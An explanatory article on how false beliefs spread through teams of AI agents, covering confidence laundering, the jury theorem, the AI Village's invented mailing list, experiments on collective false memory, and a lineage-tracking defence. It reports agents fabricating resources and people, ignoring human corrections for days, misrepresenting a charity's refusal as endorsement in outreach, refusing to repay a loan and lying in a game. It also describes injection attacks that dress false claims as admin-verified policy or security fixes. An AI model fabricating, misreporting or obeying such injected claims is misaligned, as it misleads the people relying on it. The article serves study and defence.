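# Epistemic failures in groups of people and AI systems: how false beliefs spread and what stops them

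## What it means for a group of people and AI systems to hold a false belief

Epistemic failures are failures in forming, checking or passing on beliefs. Some occur only in groups. A committee can settle on a forecast that none of its members would have made alone, and a rumour can spread through a newsroom until everyone treats it as common knowledge. Mathematicians and psychologists have long studied such failures among people. Many groups now also include AI agents. An agent is a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) that acts over many steps, with tools, a memory or both.

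Some of these groups consist only of agents. In Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, for example, several agents can share a task list, claim jobs from it and message one another directly. Other groups include people. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes staff and agents working together in the company's chat channels. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups for the Australian government, and report in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that deliberately assembled teams of agents were still rare outside programming in mid-2026. But agents working for different people can already interact through the documents, calendars and code that those people share.

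Whether a program can believe anything is disputed. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs of the human kind. The paper avoids this dispute by defining such agents by how they affect the knowledge around them. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses "belief" as a working term, without making any claim about human-like minds. *Believed but Not Said* (2026), a study of discussions among models, gives a measurable definition, in which an agent's private belief is the answer it gives from its current context. Context is the text a model reads before it writes its next output, including messages from other agents. The measure is a little imprecise because wording the question differently could produce somewhat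 different answers.

A group can be said to hold a belief when most of its members stably agree on it. If the belief is false, researchers call this false consensus. But members' public statements can differ from their private answers, so a group may appear to hold a belief that few of its members hold. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) tests for this by having each agent decide alone, then see ambiguous public signals from its peers, and then report both a public decision and an estimate of what the others privately think. Groups could converge in public on outcomes that their members had not supported in private, because the agents misjudged one another's views.

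### How claims travel between agents

Agents exchange information as text by sending messages, saving files that others open later, and writing memory notes that an agent reads at the start of a new session. A file or note may reach its reader long after the circumstances that produced it have passed. Anthropic observes that agents in teams of people and agents build their understanding entirely from what the team has written down in chat, code, documents and meeting notes. If a person says "it's Tuesday, I think" in a doubtful tone and the minutes record only "Tuesday", an agent reading them can't tell that the speaker was unsure.

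A model that reads a colleague's sentence therefore cannot see how well founded it was. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, trace how this information is lost. Suppose an agent has to fill in the year in which a company began trading, and its evidence is almost evenly split between 1987 and 1989. The form has room for one year, so the agent writes 1987. An agent with conclusive evidence for 1987 would write the same thing, so nobody can tell from the entry how strong the evidence was. The next agent takes the year as a premise, and the completed field makes the guess look as if someone had checked it. Shi and colleagues call this confidence laundering. The next agent may still discover that 1987 conflicts with something else, but it then has to rediscover a doubt that the first agent already had.

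When Shi and colleagues attached a signal of uncertainty to the handoff between agents, overconfidence in the receiving agent fell in every model they tested. Choosing what to attach is difficult, however. *LProp* (2026) points out that a bare confidence score leaves out the alternatives that were considered, which a later agent needs if it is to revise the decision, while a full description gives every later step more text to process.

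The simplest signal would be the one people use, a hedging phrase such as "probably" or "I think". *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether such phrases have a consistent meaning when models use them. Liu and Cohan asked a model the same question repeatedly and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the original sentence, taking fewer contradictions to mean that the model was more confident. They then averaged the confidence of all sentences with a given phrase to find how much confidence that phrase stood for. The study covered 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions. The phrases were fairly consistent within one kind of question, where a phrase's average missed the confidence behind new sentences by 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across different kinds of question,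 the error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29.

Most models seemed to rank their phrases in a consistent order, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the agreement between rankings for one model, Qwen3-32B, dropped from 0.88 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement. So readers can learn something from the presence of a hedge in a colleague's message, but not much from its wording.

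### Accident, deception and self-deception

False beliefs can enter a group in three ways, and it is useful to name them by origin.

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no support in its sources. Hallucination propagation happens when other members of the group adopt the statement and reuse it as fact, without anyone intending to deceive. In a public experiment called the AI Village, for example, four agents spent days looking for a mailing list that one of them had made up. Reid and colleagues use a related term, cascading reliability failure, for the passing of an erroneous output from agent to agent.

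In epistemic hijacking, an outsider deliberately steers the group's beliefs by exploiting the signs its members use to judge reliability. One such sign is the number of speakers who make the same claim. *Believed but Not Said* examines how a few agents that repeat a false claim can mislead the others, an attack that requires only the ability to join the conversation. Marchal and colleagues describe a variant in which colluding agents generate content that appears to come from several independent sources. An attacker could also exploit reputation by earning the group's trust before lying. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measured belief shifts in 40 freely downloadable models during Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles and accusations, and found uncritical belief in speakers the models had come to trust.

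However, a manipulated belief can weaken as agents pass it on. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), manipulated comments shifted the judgment of the agent that read them, which then passed its conclusion down a chain. Withholding the comments from later agents cut the shift by 54% over two handoffs.

In group self-delusion, a group creates and sustains a false belief through its own interaction. This needs no outside deceiver and doesn't always start with a false statement. In *Phantom Consensus*, for example, agents misread one another's ambiguous signals. Reid and colleagues also describe shared-understanding drift, in which agents keep adapting to each other's vocabulary and habits until what they collectively believe no longer matches the facts, even though each agent reasons validly from the information it has.

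"Epistemic hijacking" and "group self-delusion" are descriptive labels, not settled technical terms. Reid and colleagues' long glossary has entries for false consensus and drift, but not for either of these. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) divide the subject differently in *AI Epistemic Risks*, sorting by mechanism: persuasion and manipulation, people handing over their thinking to machines, and feedback loops.

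Real cases also mix these origins. An outsider may plant a false page that one agent reads and repeats, and from there the claim spreads as an honest mistake would. The origin matters because it determines where a safeguard is needed. Checking each claim when it first appears can stop an accident. To stop a hijacker, the group also has to check who is speaking and whether sources that look separate are really the same one. Neither check helps much when the group forms a false belief from messages that were each true.

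### Condorcet's jury theorem

All this leaves open why anyone should expect a group to do better than its members in the first place. The oldest mathematical answer is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets it out, the theorem concerns a choice between two options, such as guilty or innocent, which a group settles by majority vote. It rests on two conditions:

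- Competence: each voter is right with the same probability *p*, and *p* is greater than one half.
- Independence: given the correct answer, one voter's mistake tells an observer nothing about whether another voter is mistaken too.

Another survey, also titled *Jury theorems*, distinguishes two conclusions that follow: larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows without limit.

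Take five independent voters, each right 60% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are. There are ten ways to pick which three are right, five ways to pick four, and one way for all five:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259
- all five right: 0.6⁵ = 0.078

The total is 0.683, so the majority is right about 68% of the time, 8 percentage points more than any one voter. With 25 such voters the figure is about 85%, and with 101 it is about 98%. When each voter is right less than half the time, the majority does worse than any one voter. If five voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time, and adding more such voters lowers that figure further.

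By the same reasoning, people often try to get better answers from AI by asking several models and taking the most common reply. The gain depends on both conditions, but independence is the easier one to lose, because members of a group may be alike from the start or become alike by talking.

### Alike from the start

Suppose the five voters never communicate but find the same questions hard. Each is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 30% of the time on the hard half, which still averages 60%. The majority is right on 99% of the easy questions and 16% of the hard ones, or 58% overall, which is slightly worse than asking one voter. A panel of 101 would do worse still, because it would get nearly every easy question right and nearly every hard one wrong, for about 50% overall.

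AI models are at particular risk of this because copies of one model differ only in their context and the software around them. In a harmless example from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. Different models can also share training data and therefore blind spots, and measurements show that they often pick the same wrong answer. Reid and colleagues call this the structural pathway to false consensus, and suggest varying the models and their instructions to counter it.

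### Alike by talking

The other route, which Reid and colleagues call the dynamic pathway, begins with members whose answers differ. The five independent voters in the earlier example are each right 60% of the time on every question. If all five happen to agree, there is an 88% chance that they are right, because five independent voters would rarely all be wrong at once. If the first voter speaks and the other four copy the answer, the group is always unanimous but still right only 60% of the time. An onlooker who sees only the final vote cannot tell the two situations apart. That is why, as *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) argues, agreement between agents is by itself an unreliable sign that they are correct.

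*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research on human groups and reports that pooling independent judgments improves accuracy. Once people can see each other's answers, the range of opinion narrows, the group's error rises and its members grow overconfident. Discussion can also help, since a colleague may offer a good argument or a missing fact. Connected groups reliably reach consensus, but that consensus tracks the truth only when influence is spread widely enough that a few prominent members do not dominate.

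Conformity differs from learning in that a person changes an answer merely because others hold a different one, not because of their evidence. The classic demonstration is a series of experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch in the 1950s. Asch seated one real participant among several actors and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The task was so easy that people working alone almost never got it wrong. On most rounds the actors all named the same wrong line, and participants went along with them about a third of the time. Roughly a quarter of participants never did. Some of those who went along said afterwards that they had doubted their own eyes, and others said they had not wanted to stand out. Participants conformed much less often when they could write their answers privately.

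Sycophancy is a related tendency of language models to agree with or flatter whoever they are talking to. Reid and colleagues trace it to training, in which developers shape models to be agreeable to users, and say that among agents the same disposition becomes deference to the apparent consensus. Sycophancy is still worth distinguishing from conformity to a majority, and *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* cites separate studies for conformity to majorities and to users. In a conversation between one person and one chatbot, sycophancy can make the two agree even though there is no majority to follow.

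Conformity works through what members see of each other, so its remedy also differs from the one for shared blind spots. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the other agents' answers until each agent has given its own, and varying the order in which they speak. Hiding answers doesn't help when five copies of one model would have made the same mistake separately. It matters a good deal when agents start out with different answers, because each agent that gives way enlarges the majority that the next one sees. In this respect, their situation is worse than that of Asch's participants, who faced a fixed number of actors.

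## The AI Village and the mailing list that never existed

In April 2025 a charity called AI Digest started the AI Village, a project that gave four AI agents a computer each, internet access and a shared group chat, and let the public watch. The agents worked on long, open-ended goals for two hours every weekday, and in the first months any viewer could write to them in the chat. The search for the invented mailing list took place that summer, and the organisers' records show much of how the belief spread.

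### Four days of searching

The agents' goal at the time was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The four agents were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 invented a budget and a phone while looking for a venue. Sonnet 3.7 negotiated with one venue by email before learning that the price was $7,500, which exceeded the invented budget. AI Digest eventually asked the agents to stop looking and pick a park. o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco, and Sonnet 3.7 made a sign-up form and began advertising the event.

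Then o3 brought up a mailing list of 93 people. It told Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list, and Sonnet 3.7 took this as an instruction to create a file. The file was empty and was named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story.

All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the list, even though several people told them more than once that it had never existed. Opus 4 tried to "rebuild" it from the addresses in its own mailbox, which produced a list of the agents and AI Digest's helpdesk. Sonnet 3.7 did much the same and added three venues. o3 later added some San Francisco media outlets. The group now had mailing lists with real addresses, but not those of people who had asked to come. The agents finally accepted that there had never been a list. The event went ahead on 18 June, and 23 people came.

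In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, AI Digest's review of the year, Tekofsky reports that the search took more than eight hours of every agent's time, roughly a sixth of the project's total of about 48 hours.

That total comes from a page in AI Digest's timeline, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the page's summary, which comes with a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. The summary disagrees with the recap in places. For example, it puts the search before the choice of the park and gives the number of guests as about 25. It also includes a message from one of the organisers about a similar false belief, that responses to the sign-up form had been lost. The organiser told the agents that this was wrong, and that probably "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory".

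### How the list got into the agents' memories

A language model keeps nothing from one use to the next, so an agent that works for weeks needs written notes. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the setup as of June 2026. Before each action, the agent reads a prompt containing fixed instructions, its memory file, and the latest chat messages and actions. After every 40 actions, AI Digest's software encourages it to write down anything worth keeping. The new note goes at the end of the memory file, and the agent starts a fresh session without the older messages. When the file grows too long, the agent has to condense it. The numbers may have been different in mid-2025, but the agents already wrote and organised their own memories.

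Doubts tend to disappear in this process. Christine Kozobarich, who followed the Village for a magazine article, reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that agents often catch their own mistakes within a session, because they can compare what they believe with a log of what they did. After enough summaries, only the conclusion is left. A memory may contain "I verified before reporting" without any record of what the agent checked. This is the confidence laundering that Shi and colleagues describe, except that the sender and the receiver can be the same agent a day apart.

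The list may have started as a placeholder. When o3 couldn't find information, it often made up a plausible substitute so it could carry on. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a test in which AI Digest gave agents empty memories and simple jobs such as opening a Twitter account or making a personal website. o3 invented a name and password for the account and an entire person, "Alex Doe", for the website. The organisers found that o3 made up details far more than the other models did, and they guess that it later forgot which ones were invented as its memory was condensed. The 93 names would fit this pattern, but nobody has shown that they began this way.

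The other agents could now find a file with the right name, including the right number, but it was empty. It could be empty because the list had never existed or because an export had failed, and an agent that already believed in the list would naturally favor the second explanation. Searching couldn't settle the question either, since agents could fail to find the list whether it was lost or had never existed.

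Each agent could also take the others' belief as support for its own. But colleagues who only repeat the first speaker add no evidence, like the voters who copy the first vote. To tell repetition from independent confirmation, an agent needs the claim's provenance, a record of where the claim first came from and who passed it on. A memory that contains only "we have a 93-person list" lacks that record.

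It is less clear why the corrections failed for so long. One possible reason is how the agents' memory works. A person's chat message stays in the prompt only while it is recent, so unless an agent writes the correction down and deletes the old note, it starts its next session with the note about the list still in memory. The agents also had some reason to distrust strangers, since Binksmith recalls that viewers sometimes trolled them or sent them on random quests. Searching also left its own records. Kozobarich describes an undated incident in which agents hallucinated a document, searched for it for a day, and took people's denials for gaslighting. Their logs were evidence that they had searched, but not that the document existed.

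The organisers explain the spread in slightly different ways. Tekofsky attributes it to "sycophantic agreement", while the recap describes the other agents as taking things at face value. The recap's description seems to fit better, because the agents spent days on the search and tried to reconstruct the list from their own mail. An agent that was only being agreeable could have said yes to o3 and gone back to its own work.

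Not everything that one agent shares becomes a group belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed the other agents an illustration for the story, and they ignored it. Gemini then seemed to forget about its artwork. AI Digest says it doesn't yet know why some information enters the agents' collective memory and some doesn't.

A later episode shows that writing down the truth doesn't always stop a false claim from spreading. In late 2025, several Claude agents were promoting a web tool that helped people check whether they qualified for benefits. The charity Heifer International turned it down in separate replies to two of them. Claude Opus 4.1 understood that it had been turned down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the group that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, which it called "social proof". Opus 4.1 had both this claim and its own record of the refusal in memory, but still told other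 charities that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

Shared notes don't fully explain this. When the same agents promoted a word game, they invented teachers who used it in class, even without a colleague's misreading to build on. They may just write promotional email this way. The mailing list is a clearer example of a false belief spreading, because none of the agents had anything to gain from believing in it.

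### A controlled test of collective false memory

Tekofsky calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". It has only one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, and a second run might have gone differently. Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested something similar under controlled conditions in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They named the phenomenon after the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory. The original example is the widespread recollection that Nelson Mandela, who died in 2013, had died in prison in the 1980s.

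Xu and colleagues assembled 4,838 multiple-choice questions on history, common misconceptions, general knowledge and specialist subjects, and had a language model pick the most tempting wrong answer to each. They then asked 13 models the questions. Each model answered first alone, then again after a discussion in which all the other agents argued for the chosen wrong answer with made-up evidence.

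There were two kinds of group. In the plain group the agents simply took turns supporting the wrong answer. In the role-playing group, five agents had separate jobs:

- one stated the false answer
- one added invented details
- one agreed, to give the impression of a majority
- one endorsed the answer in the language of an expert
- one expressed doubts and then let the others win it over

Xu and colleagues also tested short-term and long-term versions. In the short-term version, the model answered with the discussion still in its context. In the long-term version, the discussion was condensed into a brief summary of beliefs, and the model answered alone with only that summary, much as a Village agent starts a new session.

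Their main measure is the reality shift rate, the share of the questions a model got right by itself that it got wrong after the discussion. A model that answers 80 questions correctly alone and then gets 20 of those wrong has a rate of 25%. The table gives results for seven of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Wrong when alone | Shift, plain group, at once | Shift, plain group, from summary | Shift, role-playing group, at once |
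|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 | 27 | 3 | 31 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20 | 15 | 11 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 40 | 34 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 46 | 37 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 53 | 49 | 64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 | 67 | 48 | 69 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 45 | 62 | 85 | 99 |

Every model gave up some correct answers. With the role-playing group, GPT-5's overall error rate rose from 18% to 42%, and Qwen3-235B's from 25% to 75%. When they answered immediately, nine of the 13 models were more vulnerable to the role-playing group than to the plain one.

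The table omits the role-playing group's effect after a summary because the published figures for it are inconsistent. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-5 lost only 2% of its correct answers in that condition but got 39% of all questions wrong. It got 18% wrong when answering alone, so losing 2% of its correct answers could bring the total to 19% at most. The figures for most of the other models have a smaller mismatch of the same kind.

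Knowing a subject well gave the models little protection. They got only 9% of general knowledge questions wrong when answering alone, but the plain group talked them out of 48% of their correct answers. Larger models weren't reliably safer. The share of correct answers overturned in at least one of the four discussions was lower for GPT-5 (48%) than for GPT-4o-mini (68%), but in the Qwen3 family it rose slightly with model size, from 89% to 92%.

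Xu and colleagues varied the number of agents for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the plain group, the shift rate rose from about 37% with one agent to about 56% with seven, then levelled off. In the role-playing group, it peaked at six agents, and with nine or more the models made fewer errors than they did alone. Xu and colleagues think that such a large, well-coordinated group looks suspicious and makes the model more careful. That is possible, but the experiment measured the models' answers, not whether they were suspicious.

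The most interesting result for the Village is that, with the plain group, 12 of the 13 models had lower shift rates when they answered from a summary than when they answered at once. Only Llama3.1-8B became more convinced. So writing a false belief into memory as a single summary usually weakens it, perhaps because the summary omits the persuasive details and the model relies on what it learned in training. A Village agent had no such knowledge, since its training data could not have covered whether its own team had a mailing list. It also read the claim again every day, in its memory and in its colleagues' messages, whereas the models in the experiment read one summary once.

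### What the remedies did

Xu and colleagues first tried two sets of written instructions. One, which they call cognitive anchoring, requires the model to settle on an answer from its own knowledge, compare the group's account with it, and justify any change. The other, source scrutiny, requires the model to look for speakers who seem to be playing a part and to treat an unusually neat consensus as a sign of manipulation.

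Cognitive anchoring and source scrutiny both helped a great deal. When GPT-4o faced the role-playing group, anchoring cut the shift rate from 56% to 17%, and source scrutiny cut it to 25%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate fell from 64% to 25% and 35%, respectively. Anchoring worked better while the discussion was still in view, except with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the two were about equal. After a summary, they worked about equally well.

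An agent that ignores its colleagues avoids their mistakes but can't learn from what they get right. Xu and colleagues examined this trade-off when they trained two smaller models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to resist false memories. Training only on examples of a model resisting a misleading group cut Llama's shift rate with the role-playing group from 99% to 18%. But when every other agent supported the correct answer, the trained model abandoned 38.5% of the answers it had got right by itself, compared with 1.5% before training. It seems to have learned to reject whatever the group said.

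Adding a second set of examples, in which the group supplied a correction or a useful detail, largely solved the problem. The model trained on both sets had a shift rate of 21.5% with the misleading role-playing group and 1.1% with the correct one. The combined training reduced the shift rate by an average of 74% across both models and all four kinds of discussion.

But the 1.1% figure covers only questions the model had already answered correctly. It doesn't measure how often the trained model accepts a correction after answering incorrectly, which the Village agents failed to do for four days.

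The instructions wouldn't have transferred easily to the mailing list either. Cognitive anchoring requires some prior knowledge to anchor to, and source scrutiny is meant to detect manipulation, but there was none. The agents needed to find out who had first mentioned the list and whether anyone had ever seen a name on it. The Village now has a tool that could help, which lets an agent ask a question about a past period and have another model answer it after reading the full chat from that time. Kozobarich found that this hadn't made the record part of the agents' everyday memory. The agents also wrote histories and lists of lessons but seldom went back to them.

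### Newer models in the Village

AI Digest removed o3 from the Village after it had spread hallucinated information for months. Tekofsky reports that by the end of 2025 its successor, GPT-5.2, had not shown the habit of inventing resources such as a phone or a budget. Newer models in the Village seem to make up less, but as a group they can still convince each other of things that aren't true.

In the clearest 2026 example, AI Digest asked 12 agents in March, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, to build a video game together. Each day every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a one had to put a reference to eggs into the game without getting caught. Tekofsky recounts in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that technical problems had made GPT-5 unusually quiet, and the others grew wary of it. DeepSeek-V3.2 then examined the blank spaces in a script that GPT-5 had written and claimed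 to see the word "EGG" in them, though there was no such pattern. The other agents went along with DeepSeek, and the group voted unanimously to remove GPT-5, which had never been a saboteur. Some suspicion was reasonable in a game with real saboteurs, and a vote to exclude a player doesn't require certainty, but any of the other agents could have checked the code.

Kozobarich describes the opposite error in the same game, where the group came to doubt something true. Claude Sonnet 4.5 let slip in the chat that it was a saboteur, and Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out. Sonnet denied having said it. When Opus 4.6 produced the time-stamped logs, Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Some agents couldn't find the message, and the one that had spotted it apologised for "amplifying unverified information". Sonnet had a reason to lie in the game, so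 this wasn't an innocent mistake like the mailing list, but it still shows that a confident denial could outweigh a written record.

Another case, from August 2026, involves memory more directly, though the evidence is weaker. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed play money on Manifold Markets, a site for betting on future events, and refused to pay it back. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page lists a post about the unpaid loan. The account of what the agents came to believe is from *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by a viewer, floomf2653, who links most steps to the Village's recordings. The agents had cause for alarm, because someone had broken into Opus 4.6's account on the site. An agent called GLM-5.2 then described users' requests for repayment as a coordinated "pressure campaign", and the phrase ended up in the agents' memories. The next day Opus 4.5 found a message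 in which it had passed on a request for full repayment. It didn't remember sending the message, which no longer fitted the group's agreed story, and it came to believe that someone had impersonated it. According to floomf2653, GLM-5.2 accepted this because it matched the pattern the agent was already looking for.

Agents in the Village have also come to differ more in how they treat each other's claims. AI Digest's *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, published after the Village had grown to 27 agents, describes Claude Opus 4.7 instantly agreeing to an inadequate proposal from GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7's memory seemed to have primed it to seek consensus. But when DeepSeek-V3.2 tried to impose a made-up performance measure on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to go along.

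Sometimes the group corrects one of its members. By June 2026 Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the agents that had searched for the mailing list, had spent weeks convinced that a hostile adversary was sabotaging its computer. It had written a manifesto with what it called "irrefutable proof", according to AI Digest's *Saving Gemini*. The organisers asked the other agents to help. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), the other agents talked Gemini through its fears, and it ran some basic tests of its network connection. The tests disproved the sabotage theory, and Gemini formally withdrew it the same afternoon. A test could disprove Gemini's theory within minutes. The agents looking for the mailing list never got such a result, because after each failed search the file could still have been somewhere else.

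## One error inserted into a team of agents

Nobody planted the mailing list in the AI Village, so it is unclear exactly when each agent came to believe in it, or whether a different arrangement of the group would have stopped the belief from spreading. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by writing a false claim, giving it to one agent and tracking where it goes. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu et al., 2026) did this with six widely used software frameworks for running teams of agents and described the results using the mathematics of epidemics.

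### Counting the agents that have adopted a claim

Xie and colleagues track one claim at a time, each small enough to be plainly right or wrong, such as the name of the software package that a project needs. The claim is an error if it contradicts the facts or if the material available to the agent doesn't support it. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or depends on it, but not if the agent mentions it only to reject it.

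Error coverage, written S(t), is the share of agents that hold the claim at round t, averaged over many runs. If two agents out of five hold it, coverage in that run is 0.4. The experimenter sets a threshold τ (tau) in advance, and the team has reached false consensus when S(t) stays above it for a set number of rounds. Requiring several rounds excludes a claim that most agents accept briefly and then drop.

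### A false claim as an infection

The model has two main parameters. The adoption rate β (beta) is the probability that an agent takes up the claim after reading a message from one colleague who holds it. The recovery rate δ (delta) is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round, whether because it spots the mistake, checks a source or simply stops mentioning it. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim at round t, then its probability in the next round is

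s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏ (1 − β × s_j(t))]

The term before the plus sign covers agents that already held the claim and kept it. The rest covers agents that did not hold it but have now adopted it from at least one of the agents, j, whose messages they read. The product (∏) is the chance that none of those agents passes it on.

Suppose that agents A, B and C all read one another's messages, that β is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, and that only A starts with the false claim:

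- Round 1: A keeps the claim with probability 0.9. B and C each adopt it with probability 0.5. Coverage is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.63.
- Round 2: B still holds the claim from before with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If B didn't hold it, the chance that A or C now passes it on is 1 − (0.55 × 0.75) = 0.59. That brings B to 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.74, and C is the same. A is at 0.85, and coverage is 0.78.
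- Round 3: coverage is 0.84, and in later rounds it levels off at about 0.87.

When τ is 0.75 and two rounds are required, this team reaches false consensus in round 3. If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.5 instead, coverage falls from 0.33 at the start to 0.23, then 0.16, then 0.10, and the claim dies out.

While few agents hold the claim, it grows in the model if β × ρ is greater than δ and shrinks if β × ρ is less than δ. Here ρ (rho) is the spectral radius of the network, which roughly measures how much the connections between agents let a message multiply as they repeat it. When every agent reads every other agent, ρ is the number of agents minus one, so it is 2 in the example. The claim therefore grows in the first case, where β × ρ is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and δ is 0.1, and shrinks in the second, where β × ρ is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and δ is 0.5.

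In a one-way chain, where each agent reads only the one before it, ρ is zero because no message loops back. The test therefore never predicts growth in such a chain, even though a claim can still travel from one end to the other. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated measure of risk.

### Star, chain and mesh

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by putting a random codeword into a team of five agents and counting how many repeated it exactly over five rounds. They ran each arrangement 20 times and chose the values that best reproduced the observed coverage.

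| Arrangement | β | δ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star (four agents exchange messages with a central one) | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Chain (each agent reads the one before it) | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Mesh (every agent reads every other) | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The low adoption rate in the mesh doesn't make the mesh safe, because each agent reads messages from four others every round. If all four use the codeword, the chance that at least one passes it on is 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%.

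The fitted curves follow the data closely, but each has two adjustable numbers and only four points to match. Because a codeword is neither true nor false, agents have no reason to doubt it. Recovery rates near zero therefore show that agents seldom stopped copying a harmless string, but they are weak evidence of how often agents correct a mistake.

In a more realistic test by Xie and colleagues, the instructions for the first agent to act included an outdated notice that a data source had moved. Every agent came to rely on the notice in five of the six frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth, LangChain. Including a reviewer in the team did not reliably prevent this. However, agents are supposed to follow their instructions, so an error placed there is unusually likely to spread.

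The researchers also played an outsider who could only add a message to the conversation. A bare false claim almost never reached the finished work, except in MetaGPT, where it did so in 47% of mathematical tasks. The researchers then tried two other versions of the claim. One added "per company policy" or "verified by admin", and the other presented the claim as an emergency fix for a security hole that didn't exist. In five of the six frameworks, these versions reached the finished work in 77% to 100% of runs, depending on the task. In CrewAI, they did so in 32% to 52%.

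This is a very simple form of epistemic hijacking. It also means that β isn't a fixed property of a team, because the same agents, connected in the same way, mostly ignored a bare claim but mostly accepted it once it came with a label of authority. When Xie and colleagues fitted their model to the logs of these attacks, the model's typical error was about 17 percentage points of coverage, compared with 3 to 7 points for the codewords.

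### Tracking the lineage of each claim

An early correction leaves less to undo. In one test, corrections at the second, fourth and sixth steps of a job came after an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated output. These figures measure the amount of faulty output, which almost inevitably grows with time, rather than how hard it was for the agents to change course. They are still a reason to catch a false claim before other agents build on it.

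The defence that Xie and colleagues propose is a layer of software that reads every message before delivery. It keeps a lineage graph, a running record of each claim, where the claim came from, and which other claims support or contradict it. This is the provenance that the AI Village agents lacked. Suppose an agent writes, "The figures come from the new database, and sales rose by 4%." The software handles this in four steps:

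1. A small language model splits the message into two claims, one about the database and one about sales.
2. Another program compares each claim with those already confirmed in the record. It marks a claim green if the record supports it, red if the record contradicts it, and yellow if the record doesn't settle the matter.
3. A yellow claim either goes to a verifier, which looks for evidence, or travels on with a label saying that it is uncertain. It doesn't enter the record as confirmed unless the verifier finds support.
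4. If any claim is red, the software holds back the message and returns it to its author with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed attempts it removes the claim and sends the rest.

Of the three settings, Speed labels yellow claims without checking them, Balanced checks those from agents in influential positions, such as the one that writes the summary, and Strict checks them all. Xie and colleagues tested these settings in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph against the bare claim and both dressed-up versions. They compared them with three alternatives: asking each agent to review its own output, filtering whole messages, and controlling which agents may pass work to which others. They measured compute use in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

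| Defence | Finished work free of the claim | Free of the claim and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Message filter | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Routing guard | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |
| Lineage, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Lineage, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Lineage, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

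The message filter and the routing guard kept the false claim out of most results largely by stopping the job. The lineage software could remove one claim and let the rest of the message through, so the team usually finished the job. Strict used almost three times as many tokens as Speed, and its share of usable results was 5 percentage points higher.

These averages include the bare claims, which agents tended to resist anyway. Without them, about 86% of results under Speed are clean. LangGraph was the weakest framework. Under Speed, it kept out only 58% of the claims that cited company policy, and no setting kept out more than 77% of the fake security fixes.

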